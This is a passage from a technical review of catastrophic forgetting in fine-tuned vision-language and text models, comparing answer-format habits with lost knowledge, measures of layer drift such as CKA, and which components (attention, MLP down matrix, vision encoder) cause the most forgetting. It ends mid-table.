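Hwang and colleagues use a multiple-choice version of IconQA, and the model failed only on benchmarks with a different format. If it had lost perception, reasoning or knowledge, it should also have done badly on MMBench, which tests all three. Lost knowledge is also a poor explanation for the zero on GQA, because many GQA questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that could not see the picture would get some of them right by guessing. The model probably now treats every question as multiple choice and replies, for example, with an option's letter.

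This is an inference from scores. Confirming it would require reading the replies, or rewording the prompts and checking whether the open-ended scores return. A more lenient scorer would help only if the replies still contained the answer. For example, it could recover "airplane" from "The airplane is 8", but it could not recover the answer from "B" alone.

Part of the gain on the target task also probably reflects a change in answer format rather than skill. NVILA scored 0.1 on IconQA before fine-tuning and 95.0 afterwards. Since 0.1 is far below guessing on a multiple-choice test, the original model was probably answering in a form that the scorer's exact matching rejected. The much larger LLaVA-1.5-7B also started at 0.1 but reached only 44.4, and it kept scores between 50 and 58 on the four open-ended benchmarks. It may have adopted the new format less completely.

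Caption training produced a different pattern in NVILA. After full fine-tuning on COCO captions, its TextVQA score fell from 70.8 to 8.1, but its OCR-VQA score fell only from 69.4 to 65.1. Both benchmarks test reading, TextVQA in everyday scenes and OCR-VQA on book covers. They are not interchangeable, but NVILA would probably not have kept a score of 65.1 on OCR-VQA if it had lost the ability to read.

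### Teaching several forms of answer

If much of the loss comes from a habit of answering in a certain way, training that does not create the habit should prevent that loss. Chen and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in sequence. They started from a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so their results concern skills learned during the sequence, not the general abilities of a finished model.

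The first of the eight tasks was ScienceQA, where the correct response is an option's letter. Later tasks required words, phrases or bounding boxes (coordinates that locate an object in the image). By the end, models answered science questions with the text of an option instead of its letter. At other points in the sequence, they gave a bounding box when the question required a word. Just after learning to classify ImageNet photographs, one model answered "Maillot", the name of an ImageNet class, when a question about text in an image required a number.

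Chen and colleagues' remedy, answer style diversification, changes the training data without changing the number of examples. They keep 80% of each task's examples as they are and use another model to rewrite the other 20% in four other styles. The five styles across all tasks are yes or no, multiple choice, short answer, brief explanation and detailed explanation.

With every weight trainable, the model ended the sequence with 2.95% accuracy on ScienceQA when trained on ordinary data and 74.50% when trained on the diversified data. The later diversified tasks had given it practice in choosing letters but had not taught it the science in ScienceQA, so most of the 72-point difference must have come from the form of its answers. Averaged over all eight tasks, making the answers more varied raised final accuracy from 35.45% to 52.85% and cut measured forgetting, the average loss since each task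 was learned, by about half, from 30.4 points to 15.4.

Diversified data did not help on one task, bounding boxes, where full fine-tuning scored 0.00% with or without it. The model may have lost the knowledge, but a score of exactly zero again suggests that it answered in the wrong form. Bounding boxes are not among the five styles, so the two tasks that followed gave the model no practice in writing them.

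To reduce what they consider essential forgetting, Chen and colleagues added a penalty during LoRA training. After each task, they identify the 2% of entries in the weight update with the largest absolute values, and the penalty discourages later updates from changing those weights. Average final accuracy was 41.59% with plain LoRA, 47.88% with diversified answers, and 58.57% with both diversified answers and the penalty. The penalty added more accuracy than diversified answers did, so under LoRA, answer styles account for the smaller part of what the two methods recovered. The penalty may have preserved more than knowledge, because limiting changes to the weights can also limit changes in the model's answering habits.

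The two categories are hard to apply to some errors. Chen and colleagues treat a well-formed wrong answer as a sign of lost knowledge. But Li and colleagues' model may have lost points on ImageWikiQA because it was still classifying each photograph instead of answering the question. If so, its wrong answers were still valid letters, and a format check would count them as essential forgetting even if the model had lost no facts.

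### Swapping parts and relearning in robot models

Robot models offer another test because they output movements, not answers that could be either a letter or a word. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) uses Pi0, which joins a pretrained vision-language backbone to an action head that turns the backbone's vectors into movements. Pi0 learned a series of simulated manipulation tasks. For the swapping test, the researchers let it rehearse only ten stored moments from each earlier task, too few to prevent heavy forgetting.

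The researchers saved the model after it had learned task $k$ and again after task $k+1$. Then they built two hybrids, each with the backbone from one save and the action head from the other, and tested both on task $k$. Each hybrid did worse than the model saved after task $k$ but better than the model saved after task $k+1$. So learning task $k+1$ had damaged performance on task $k$ through changes to both the backbone and the action head. The newer backbone caused a larger drop than the newer action head in all four groups of tasks.

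A swap cannot show whether the backbone lost information, because the old action head was trained on the old backbone's vectors. If training changes how the backbone encodes a cup, the old head may produce the wrong action even if all the information about the cup is still there.

The researchers therefore took the backbone from after task $k+1$ and retrained the model on task $k$ with that task's full dataset. They measured how many steps it needed to match its earlier best success rate, as a share of the steps it had needed the first time:

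| Group of tasks | Pi0 | Small model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |
| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |

Pi0 relearned task $k$ 10 to 16 times as fast as it had first learned it. The small model usually took longer than the first time, as expected if the new task had overwritten the old one. Some of Pi0's speed may come from skills it learned on task $k+1$ that task $k$ also needs. The small model could have benefited in the same way, but it gained nothing in three of the four groups. Fast relearning is still weaker evidence that the old knowledge survived than the return of Qwen's bird score, because Pi0 was trained on the old examples again.

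### What does not come back

None of the three models in the table of held-out scores fully recovered. After training on the medical questions, LLaVA-OneVision was 2.5 points below its original score and LLaVA-NeXT was 10 points below. Another stage of training raised LLaVA-NeXT to 52.7, still 7 points below its original score, but training on clock reading then cut it to 27.8. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical task removed the preference for numbers but introduced a milder bias, though a real loss of knowledge would leave the same gap.

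In Li and colleagues' harshest run, accuracy on unfamiliar material fell to about 28%. This drop is also hard to explain by format, because training and test both called for a single letter. The answers were valid but hardly better than guesses, as one would expect from lost knowledge. A persistent tendency to name the class of every image could also produce this pattern.

The best evidence that both processes occur together comes from text models. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented biographies until it knew every fact in two sets, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose cities, employers and other answers came only from the pool used for set B. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly returned as training continued, although the model never saw set A again, and then declined slowly without recovering.

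A simplified model explains the sequence. Each fact $i$ has a key, a vector that stands for the subject of the question:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part $\mu$, while $e_i$ belongs to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. When training on the new facts begins, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

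where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together, towards the region of the new answers. The differences between them, which encode the individual facts, survive, but the model can no longer read them out correctly.

Normalisation later reverses this common shift. It fixes the length of each hidden state, so a large common part leaves little room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another, which the model needs for new facts as well as old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, further training shrinks the common part and the old facts reappear. But the equation leaves out small effects that differ from fact to fact. These accumulate throughout training and cause the lasting decline by pushing the old hidden states in different directions.

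Palit and colleagues checked this in the transformer by splitting the change in each old fact's output scores into the average change across similar facts and a remainder specific to that fact. When they subtracted the average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The remainder kept growing for most of the training and eventually exceeded the average change.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, and tracked facts it already knew. After a collapse, the model recovered the old facts when the new ones were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned employers, but not when the new ones concerned real products and their manufacturers. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer's type, so the common shift kept helping the model, and training never reversed it. Most of those old facts were still stored, however. Removing the strongest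 direction from the update to each weight matrix restored them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Counting probably resembles the product facts more than the invented people. Its answers all come from a small part of the vocabulary, and the image provides clues to the right one, so a common shift towards numbers could persist until a different task reverses it. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that the shift kept growing throughout counting training. This is an extrapolation, because Palit and colleagues studied only text models, only one of them pretrained, and they expect recovery driven by normalisation to be weaker on real data. The nearest equivalent test for multimodal models would be to remove the strongest direction from each weight update after counting training and rerun the held-out benchmarks. If a score recovered, the knowledge behind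 it would have been hidden rather than lost, but a score that stayed low could still reflect a habit that one direction does not capture.

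## What it means for a layer to be vulnerable, and how to measure it

Calling a decoder layer vulnerable to forgetting can mean that training the layer causes the loss of old abilities, that its representations drift further than those of other layers, or that it contributes most to the change in the model's answers. These claims need different kinds of evidence and can be true of different layers.

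A made-up example shows how. A decoder has three layers and a residual stream of three numbers. A user gives it the harbour photograph and asks how many boats there are. Layer 1 writes 1 in the first position if the question asks for a count and 0 if it asks for a name. Layer 2 writes a number in the second position to represent the colour of the water. Layer 3 reads the first position and writes 2 in the third position for a count or −2 for a name. The output matrix uses only the third position, producing "3" if the number there is positive and "boat" if it is negative.

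Fine-tuning on bird names then changes layers 1 and 2. Layer 1 now writes 0 for every question, layer 2 writes −6 for the colour it used to write as 6, and the model answers "boat".

| Layer | Did its weights change? | Writes before | Writes after | Size of the change | Direct effect on the output score | Answer if its old weights return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "3" |
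| 2 | Yes | 6 | −6 | 12 | 0 | "boat" |
| 3 | No | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | "boat" |

Layer 1 caused the wrong answer, layer 2 drifted most, and only layer 3 contributed directly to the shifted output. Freezing layer 3 would not have helped, because its weights never changed.

### Intervening on layers to find the cause

To show that training a layer causes forgetting, researchers have to change which layers they train or undo the training of some layers. Each of the four available designs confounds a layer's position with another factor.

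Hwang and colleagues' design, which extends training back from the output four layers at a time, is a cumulative depth sweep. If the held-out score collapses when the sweep reaches the early layers, those layers look responsible. But every step also adds trainable weights, eight times as many at the end of the LLaVA sweep as at the start. Another of their experiments shows how much that can matter. They fine-tuned all 28 decoder layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on ImageNet-R but allowed only a randomly chosen share of the weights to change:

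| Share of weights updated | Held-out score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.3 | 22.2 |
| 10% | 54.5 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 92.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 92.3 |

The last three rows cover the same range of layers, but their held-out scores differ by up to 41 points. A random tenth of the weights in 28 layers is about as many as 2.8 complete layers contain, which is fewer than the sweep updates in its first step. So a model can change in every layer, including the earliest, and keep most of its abilities if few weights change in each. The sweep also never trains the early layers without the late ones, so it doesn't test whether training the early layers does harm by itself or only in combination with training the late ones.

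Training disjoint blocks, as Zhu and colleagues do, removes that last problem. But their two blocks are very unequal in size, with about 5.4 billion weights in the first 23 layers and 1.2 billion in the last five. A block that is too small to learn the new task will also forget little, regardless of its position. Freezing some layers also changes what the others learn. When the last five are frozen, the first 23 have to learn the task alone, and they may reach a different solution than they would in a full run.

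Training one layer at a time keeps the number of trained weights equal, since all the layers of a decoder have the same dimensions. However, a single layer may hardly learn the task at ordinary settings, and raising the learning rate would also make the updates larger. The design misses any damage that arises only when several layers change together, and it takes 28 training runs on this decoder.

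In the remaining design, researchers take a finished model, copy the original weights back into one layer or block, and rerun the benchmarks. This takes little compute, and it examines the fine-tuning run that caused the forgetting instead of a substitute. But it creates a hybrid whose parts never trained together, like the robot models with swapped backbones. The restored layer receives unfamiliar inputs, and later layers may have adapted to its tuned version, so the layer may have been partly responsible even if the old abilities stay lost. If they return, researchers still have to check the target score to see whether the new skill survived, because restoring every layer would also bring the old abilities back.

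### Measuring drift

Drift is easier to measure, since it takes only one training run and a comparison of two saved models. The simplest measure looks at the weights. If $W_l$ is a matrix in layer $l$ before fine-tuning and $W'_l$ the same matrix afterwards, the weight drift is

$$d_l = \frac{\|W'_l - W_l\|_F}{\|W_l\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A 2×2 matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5. If training changes the two zeros to 0.3 and 0.4, the change has a norm of 0.5, so the drift is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Dividing by the original norm makes large and small matrices comparable. Drift does not show whether the change matters, because a weight can change a lot with little effect if its input is near zero.

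Other measures compare the vectors that a layer produces for the same inputs before and after training. Cosine similarity compares them one input at a time. If the layer produces $x_i$ for an input before training and $y_i$ after, their cosine similarity is $x_i \cdot y_i / (\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|)$, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if the two vectors are at right angles. Researchers then average over inputs.

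Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the relations between inputs instead. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), first measure how similar every pair of examples is within each representation and then compare the two patterns. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the vector for one input, and each column has had its mean subtracted, the linear version in *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) is

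$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top} Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables of pairwise similarities. This cosine ranges from 0 to 1.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer represents four images as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning changes these vectors in one of three ways:

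| Change to all four vectors | Average cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Turn each by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Add (3, 0) to each | 0.16 | 1 |
| Shrink the second number to a tenth | 1 | 0.71 |

The rotation does not change CKA because the images keep the same relations to one another. That is sensible when comparing two separately trained networks, whose internal numbers have no natural correspondence. But the internal numbers of a fine-tuned model do correspond to those of the original, and a rotation would disrupt a frozen layer trained on the old directions. The second change does not affect CKA either, because subtracting the mean removes any shift that all inputs share. In Palit and colleagues' account, old facts become unreadable when their hidden states all move together, and a shift of that kind would leave CKA at 1.

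Sample size is another problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual way of estimating CKA can inflate similarity when there are few samples, so a layer may look stable partly because too few images were tested. A corrected estimator exists.

### Drift in small image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, combined drift measurements with interventions and placed forgetting near the output. They trained three types of convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Across the second stage of training, CKA stayed high near the input and fell sharply near the output. (The formula they print squares both norms in the denominator, which is an error, since identical representations would then not generally score 1.)

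Their interventions supported this. Resetting the last stages of a network to their earlier weights recovered more accuracy on the first five classes than resetting the first stages did. When they froze the early stages during the second task, the network still learned it. The freezing experiment is weaker evidence about forgetting because it shows that the early stages did not need to change, but not whether changing them did harm.

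Much of the information about the first task survived forgetting. One VGG network's first-task accuracy fell from 79.7% to 58.8%, but a linear classifier trained on its internal activations reached 79.0%. The same procedure on an untrained network reached only 54.3%, so training the classifier doesn't fully explain the result. After forgetting, the classifier relied less on the final layers and more on earlier ones.

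These networks could exaggerate the role of the late layers because each new CIFAR-10 task came with a new, randomly initialized output layer, whereas a multimodal decoder normally keeps its output matrix from one task to the next. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained the new output layer alone for up to five epochs before training the rest, the network forgot less. But the new output layer cannot be the whole explanation, because CKA also fell most near the output in a CIFAR-100 experiment where the tasks shared a single output layer.

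*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) revisited the CIFAR-10 experiment with a different measure. It trained linear classifiers on the features from each stage of the network, before and after the second task, to test how well those features still worked for the first task. The classifiers' accuracy barely fell at early stages and sometimes rose. It did fall near the output, but by less than the drop in CKA had suggested.

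### A doubtful result about middle layers

Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, reports that CKA in large text models fell most in middle layers, by 0.32 to 0.47, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 in early layers and 0.08 to 0.14 in late ones. The paper also reports that the attention heads whose weights changed most were concentrated in early layers. Taken at face value, these results would mean that weight drift and representation drift peak in different layers.

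The training set-up gives strong reasons not to rely on these numbers. Three of the six models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are closed, and Imanov could fine-tune them only through their providers' interfaces. The analysis needs hidden states, gradients for each task and the curvature of the loss, and the paper does not explain how Imanov could get these through such an interface. The paper also contradicts itself on basic facts. The abstract gives model sizes up to 1.5 trillion parameters, but the discussion states that the experiments did not include models above one trillion. One passage reports that forgetting was worst for the least similar tasks, but the next associates greater similarity with more forgetting.

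Even if the CKA figures were sound, they would not show whether changes in layers at a particular depth cause forgetting. The paper's freezing experiments don't test this either, because they compare attention with feed-forward layers, not early layers with middle or late ones.

### When drift does damage

A small study of a French text model shows that drift and damage can be only loosely connected. In *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension*, Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre (2025) extended a model that finds the names of people, places and organisations in transcribed speech so that it also finds phone numbers, email addresses and other personal data. They did this in two ways, by training a model on all the data together and by updating the existing model on a smaller set rich in the new types. They compared each result with the model trained only on the old types.

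Mean drift is the distance between a class's average vectors in the two models. Covariance drift measures how much the distances between a class's individual vectors changed. F1 is an accuracy score that penalises both missed and false detections.

| Class and training | Mean drift | Covariance drift | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, together | 2.20 | 0.29 | +0.2 |
| Organisations, update | 1.28 | 0.29 | −4.6 |
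| People, together | 3.52 | 0.22 | +1.7 |
| People, update | 2.96 | 0.46 | −8.2 |
| Places, together | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.9 |
| Places, update | 2.82 | 1.01 | −20.9 |

The class that moved furthest was people under joint training, and it improved. Covariance drift tracks the losses better, but for organisations it is identical in the harmless and harmful cases. The evidence covers only three classes in one model, and the joint figures compare two separately trained models instead of following one through training. It is still enough to show that a large drift does not prove forgetting.

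Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer an account of when drift matters. They assume that a layer represents each feature of its input, such as the colour yellow, as a direction. Its activation is then a sum of feature vectors $\phi_i$, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Later layers recover a feature by reading along a matching direction. How cleanly they can do so depends on the feature's allocated capacity:

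$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^{\top}\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j)^2}$$

Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If one rotates towards the other until their cosine is 0.6, both capacities fall to 1 / (1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If one then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41. Masip and colleagues call these changes overlap and fading, respectively, and argue that later layers cannot restore the lost capacity. A feature can also rotate or change length without losing capacity, while later layers still read it as before. This readout misalignment also hurts performance, but retraining the later layers can repair it. The rotation in the CKA example is of this kind.

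Their simplified model also predicts which features will move. During training on a new task with readout direction $w$, the expected update to feature $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i] = -\eta\,\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\, w$$

Here $\Sigma_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together, $\gamma_j$ how much the readout uses feature $j$, and $\beta_i$ how well feature $i$ predicts the new answers. Both terms are zero for a feature that never appears in the new data, so it does not move. A feature that appears but does not help predict the answers still moves, and nothing preserves it. Object colours would be an example when a model is trained to count.

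Masip and colleagues tested the account on a small vision transformer that learned five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence. They used a crosscoder to obtain approximate feature vectors and track them from one task to the next. Rebuilding a classifier to match the moved features restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others, which suggests that fading, rather than misalignment, was the main cause of forgetting. Capacity fell in the last layer they examined and rose in two earlier ones. They call these results preliminary. In their simplified model, adding layers made forgetting worse, but this does not identify which layers are harmful.

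### Tracing the shifted answer back to layers

The residual stream makes the third meaning of vulnerability measurable. Because the final state is a sum of what every layer added, the change in the output scores is also a sum of changes, one for each attention step and one for each MLP. Zhu and colleagues run the original and the tuned model on the same images and the same reference text, so that every position in one matches a position in the other. For the MLP of layer $l$ at position $j$ they compute

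$$\Delta z^{(l)}_{\mathrm{MLP}}(j) = U^{\top}\big(f^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(j) - f^{(l)}_{\text{base}}(j)\big)$$

and they do the same for the attention output. Each $\Delta z$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. They take its length and combine the lengths across positions into one number per layer, as a root mean square. This is the measurement that attributes most of the output shift to the last four or five layers.

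It measures where the change reaches the output, which may be far from where it began. Let $g_l(r)$ stand for everything that layer $l$ adds when it receives the residual stream $r$, and mark the tuned versions with a prime. The change in the layer's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

$$g'_l(r') - g_l(r) = \underbrace{g'_l(r') - g_l(r')}_{\text{from its own new weights}} + \underbrace{g_l(r') - g_l(r)}_{\text{inherited from earlier layers}}$$

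In the invented decoder, layer 3's change is inherited entirely from earlier layers. Zhu and colleagues' curves show only each layer's total change. One could separate the inherited part by feeding the tuned model's residual stream into the original layer, which gives $g_l(r')$ directly.

The projection also favours late layers by construction. Early layers write much of their information for later layers to use, such as the type of question, which layer 1 encodes. The output matrix may barely respond to that information, so an early change can score close to zero however much damage it does. Late layers have fewer layers after them, so more of what they write has to affect the output directly. The layer scores also don't add up to the total shift, and two layers whose changes cancel out will both look important.

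### Conditions for a fair comparison

Absolute layer numbers are hard to compare across architectures because models can have different numbers of layers. A fine-tuning depth of 20 leaves 12 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers frozen (38%), but only eight of NVILA-Lite-2B's 28 (29%). Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total, is a better basis for comparison, although layers at the same relative depth in different models may not do the same job.

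The number of trainable weights should also match. Within one decoder, researchers can do this easily by training a window of, say, four adjacent layers and moving the window from the input to the output. Matching is harder between models. The last 20 layers contain 1.4 billion weights in NVILA and 4.5 billion in LLaVA, so researchers have to choose between training equal numbers of weights and training equal shares of the decoder.

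Studies need to control update size separately from the number of weights trained, because the same number of weights can change a little or a lot. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT with the same learning rate and batch size as LLaVA-OneVision, but trained Qwen2.5-VL with twice the batch size and four times the learning rate they used for LLaVA-OneVision's decoder. Qwen's much larger drop after fine-tuning on counting could therefore come from the model or from the settings. Even equal learning rates can produce unequal weight drift, so a study should report how far each block's weights moved.

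However, windows that drift by the same amount may not learn the same amount. Ramasesh and colleagues constructed a case in which the final layer's weights changed greatly but the network forgot nothing, because the two tasks used orthogonal features. It therefore helps to also train each window to the same target score and compare held-out scores at that point, because a window that learned little would otherwise look safe.

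Finally, the held-out benchmarks should have the same content and answer format. Hwang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues have no held-out benchmarks in common. TextVQA, which Hwang and colleagues use to detect forgetting, is one of Zhu and colleagues' training tasks.

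## Which component does the damage: vision encoder, projector, attention or MLP

Every decoder layer contains both attention projections and an MLP, so training whole layers cannot show which of the two causes forgetting. Zhu and colleagues tested the attention projections, MLP, vision encoder and projector separately. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on their five tasks in sequence, updating only one component in each run. They repeated this for three task orders, one ending with clock reading, one with counting and one with bird identification.

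The table gives averages over the three orders. Learning is the gain over the original model on each task, measured right after training on that task and averaged over the five tasks. The held-out change is the average score on eight general benchmarks after the fifth task minus the original model's 76.4. The weight counts leave out the word vectors and the output matrix.

| Part trained | Weights (billions) | Learning | Held-out change |
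|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6.9 | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | 0.4 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | 0.02 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole decoder | 6.5 | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention projections | 0.8 | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention, output matrix frozen | 0.5 | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| MLP | 5.7 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP, down matrix frozen | 3.8 | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training only the attention layers achieved 80% of the learning that training the MLP did, and the held-out score barely fell. Freezing the MLP's down-projection matrix while training the rest of the MLP reduced forgetting to nearly the attention-only level, and the MLP still learned almost as much as it did when fully trained. Training the vision encoder had the worst trade-off, since it lowered held-out scores by more than it raised target-task scores.

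The original model answered 36.3% of the medical questions correctly. In the training order with counting second and medicine third, accuracy on those questions after the counting stage was 4.4% when the whole decoder was trained and 17.0% when the MLP was trained. It was 35.0% when attention alone was trained or when the down matrix was frozen.

The averages depend heavily on which task comes last. In the order that ends with clocks, training the whole model lowered the held-out score by 10.9 points and training the MLP lowered it by 3.6. Given the averages in the table, the losses in the other two orders must average about 36 points for the whole model and 22 for the MLP. One of those orders ends with counting, so no later task reverses the habit of answering with numbers. Training the vision encoder caused a larger loss than training the MLP in the order ending with clocks, but a smaller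 loss on average.

Training attention alone caused 0.6 points of forgetting and training the MLP alone caused 15.7, but training both together caused 23.3, seven points more than the sum. That extra forgetting came with less than one point of extra learning. So attention-only training is safe on this model, but changing attention may not be safe when the MLP is also trained.

### The same test on two other models

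Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaVA-NeXT, which has an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 decoder, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used only the order that ends with clocks, so the OneVision figures below are also from that order. Each cell gives learning first, then the held-out change.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +26.9 / −10.9 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
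| Vision encoder | +10.9 / −5.4 | not run alone | not run alone |
| Projector | +2.2 / −0.5 | not run alone | not run alone |
| Encoder and projector | not run | +0.1 / −13.4 | +12.1 / −6.2 |
| Whole decoder | +31.2 / −9.5 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention projections | +24.3 / +0.1 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| MLP | +32.0 / −3.6 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP, down matrix frozen | +31.3 / −0.2 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

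In all three families, models forget least when only attention is trained, and freezing the down matrix makes MLP training less damaging. Training the whole decoder causes a larger loss than the combined losses from training attention and the MLP separately. On Qwen, the separate losses add up to about 10 points, compared with 24.6 for the whole decoder.

Attention-only training caused forgetting in LLaVA-NeXT, contrary to the claim that it causes none. The model's held-out score fell 7.7 points, although the learning rate and batch size were the same as for OneVision. Most of the loss came in the last stage, when training on clocks cut the score from 58.6 to 52.1. Over the whole sequence, the worst losses were on documents (72.7 to 48.9) and charts (69.2 to 49.4), while the score on the multiple-choice SeedBench rose slightly. Because clocks came last, it is unknown whether the lost scores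 would have recovered in a later stage. Even on OneVision, Zhu and colleagues saw a little forgetting when they went on to train attention on iNaturalist, a much larger species-identification task.

Freezing the down matrix also worked less well on the other two models. On LLaVA-NeXT it reduced learning by seven points, so the model may have forgotten less partly because it changed less. On Qwen, the held-out score dropped temporarily, which the final score doesn't show. The held-out score was originally 77.9. After the counting stage, it was still 77.9 with attention-only training, but 66.1 with the down matrix frozen and 7.4 with the full MLP trained.

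Qwen's results need some caution because its counting got worse after training on counting. The original model scored 58.6%, and every run that trained any part of the decoder finished the counting stage lower, between 47.0% and 53.4%. The higher learning rate may have been too much for a model that could already count fairly well.

The results of vision-side training follow no common pattern. On LLaVA-NeXT, the first stage, training on birds, cut bird accuracy from 32.6% to 4.2%, close to guessing among 32 options, and the held-out score from 59.8 to 8.2. The held-out score fell to 2.3 after training on counting, then rose to 44.7 after medical training. The decoder's weights never changed in this run, so its knowledge was intact, and the failure must have come from the image vectors it received.

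On Qwen, the held-out score stayed within half a point of the original for four stages, then fell by more than six points during clock training. Clock training also accounted for about four-fifths of what the model learned in this run. The stable scores in the first four stages are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. After the counting stage, bird accuracy fell from 92.3% to exactly its original 81.4%, and every other score was within a point of its original value. The scores would look the same if the counting stage had started from the original weights.

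### Routing and writing

To explain why attention is so much safer to train than the MLP, Zhu and colleagues start from the idea that attention acts as a router and the MLP as a memory, which they take from work on text models by Olsson and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2021). On this view, training attention mainly changes which information the model uses, whereas training the MLP can change what it tends to output.

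The down matrix is the part of the MLP that does the writing. Let $h_i(x)$ be the activity of feature $i$ for input $x$, and $w_i$ the vector that the down matrix writes when the feature is active. The MLP's output is the sum of all $h_i(x)\,w_i$. If primes mark the values after fine-tuning, the output changes by

$$\Delta \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \big(h'_i(x) - h_i(x)\big)\, w_i + \sum_i h'_i(x)\,\big(w'_i - w_i\big)$$

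Freezing the down matrix removes the second sum. To see why that could help, suppose a feature for boats has an activity of 2 whether the user asks for a count or a caption of the harbour photograph. Training on counting changes the vector the feature writes, so that each unit of activity adds 0.5 more to the score of "3". The score then rises by 1 even when the user asks for a caption. If nothing else changes, the odds of "3" against any other token go up by a factor of 2.7.

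With the down matrix frozen, training can change the MLP's output only by changing the activities. These depend on the whole input, including the question, so the model can learn to activate its number-writing features only when someone asks for a count. Nothing in the loss requires this selectivity, because every prompt in the counting data asks for a count. Freezing the matrix also doesn't rule out any particular output, since the 18,944 fixed vectors can probably combine to point in almost any direction of the 3,584-dimensional space. But it does make a general push towards numbers less direct, which is consistent with Qwen's temporary drop.

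Zhu and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing that attention-only training was robust. They then used it to predict that freezing the down matrix would reduce forgetting, and their experiment confirmed this. They also traced the change in output scores back through the decoder and found that the MLPs contributed more than attention, often over twice as much in the later layers. Freezing the down matrix reduced the MLPs' contribution.

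Training attention together with the gate and up matrices on OneVision caused only small held-out changes, which suggests that attention adds to the damage mainly when the down matrix is also trained.

But attention also writes to the residual stream, through its own output matrix $W_O$. The attention-only runs trained that matrix and still lost little. Freezing it improved the held-out change by only 0.8 points and reduced learning by ten points. Writing to the stream is therefore not harmful in itself, and the explanation must also assume that MLPs hold the model's general preferences for words while attention mostly does not. If the explanation is right, training only the down matrix should cause more forgetting than training the gate and up matrices, even though it would change half as many weights. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

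### Could size explain it?

The MLPs have about seven times as many weights as the attention projections, but this probably isn't the only reason they forget more. The best evidence is the run with the down matrix frozen, which trained 3.8 billion weights, 4.6 times as many as attention, yet lost only 1.5 points more. Training the down matrix's 1.9 billion weights as well increased forgetting by another 13.6 points and improved learning by 0.6.

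Results from two smaller sets of weights also suggest that the number of trained weights doesn't explain the forgetting. The vision encoder has half as many weights as the attention projections, but training it lowered held-out scores by 18 times as many points. LoRA on the MLPs, with 0.5 billion trainable weights, lost 4.2 points in the task order that ends with clocks. That is slightly more than full MLP training lost, and the model learned much less. The LoRA comparison is less clean because LoRA's small matrices alter every entry of the large ones, including the down matrix.

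Size could still account for part of the benefit, because freezing any third of the MLP's weights might help. The random-mask experiments of Hwang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. The ranges below cover NVILA-Lite-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, each fine-tuned on ImageNet-R and on COCO captions:

| What stays frozen | Share of the held-out loss avoided |
|---|---|
| A random quarter of the weights | 5% to 29% |
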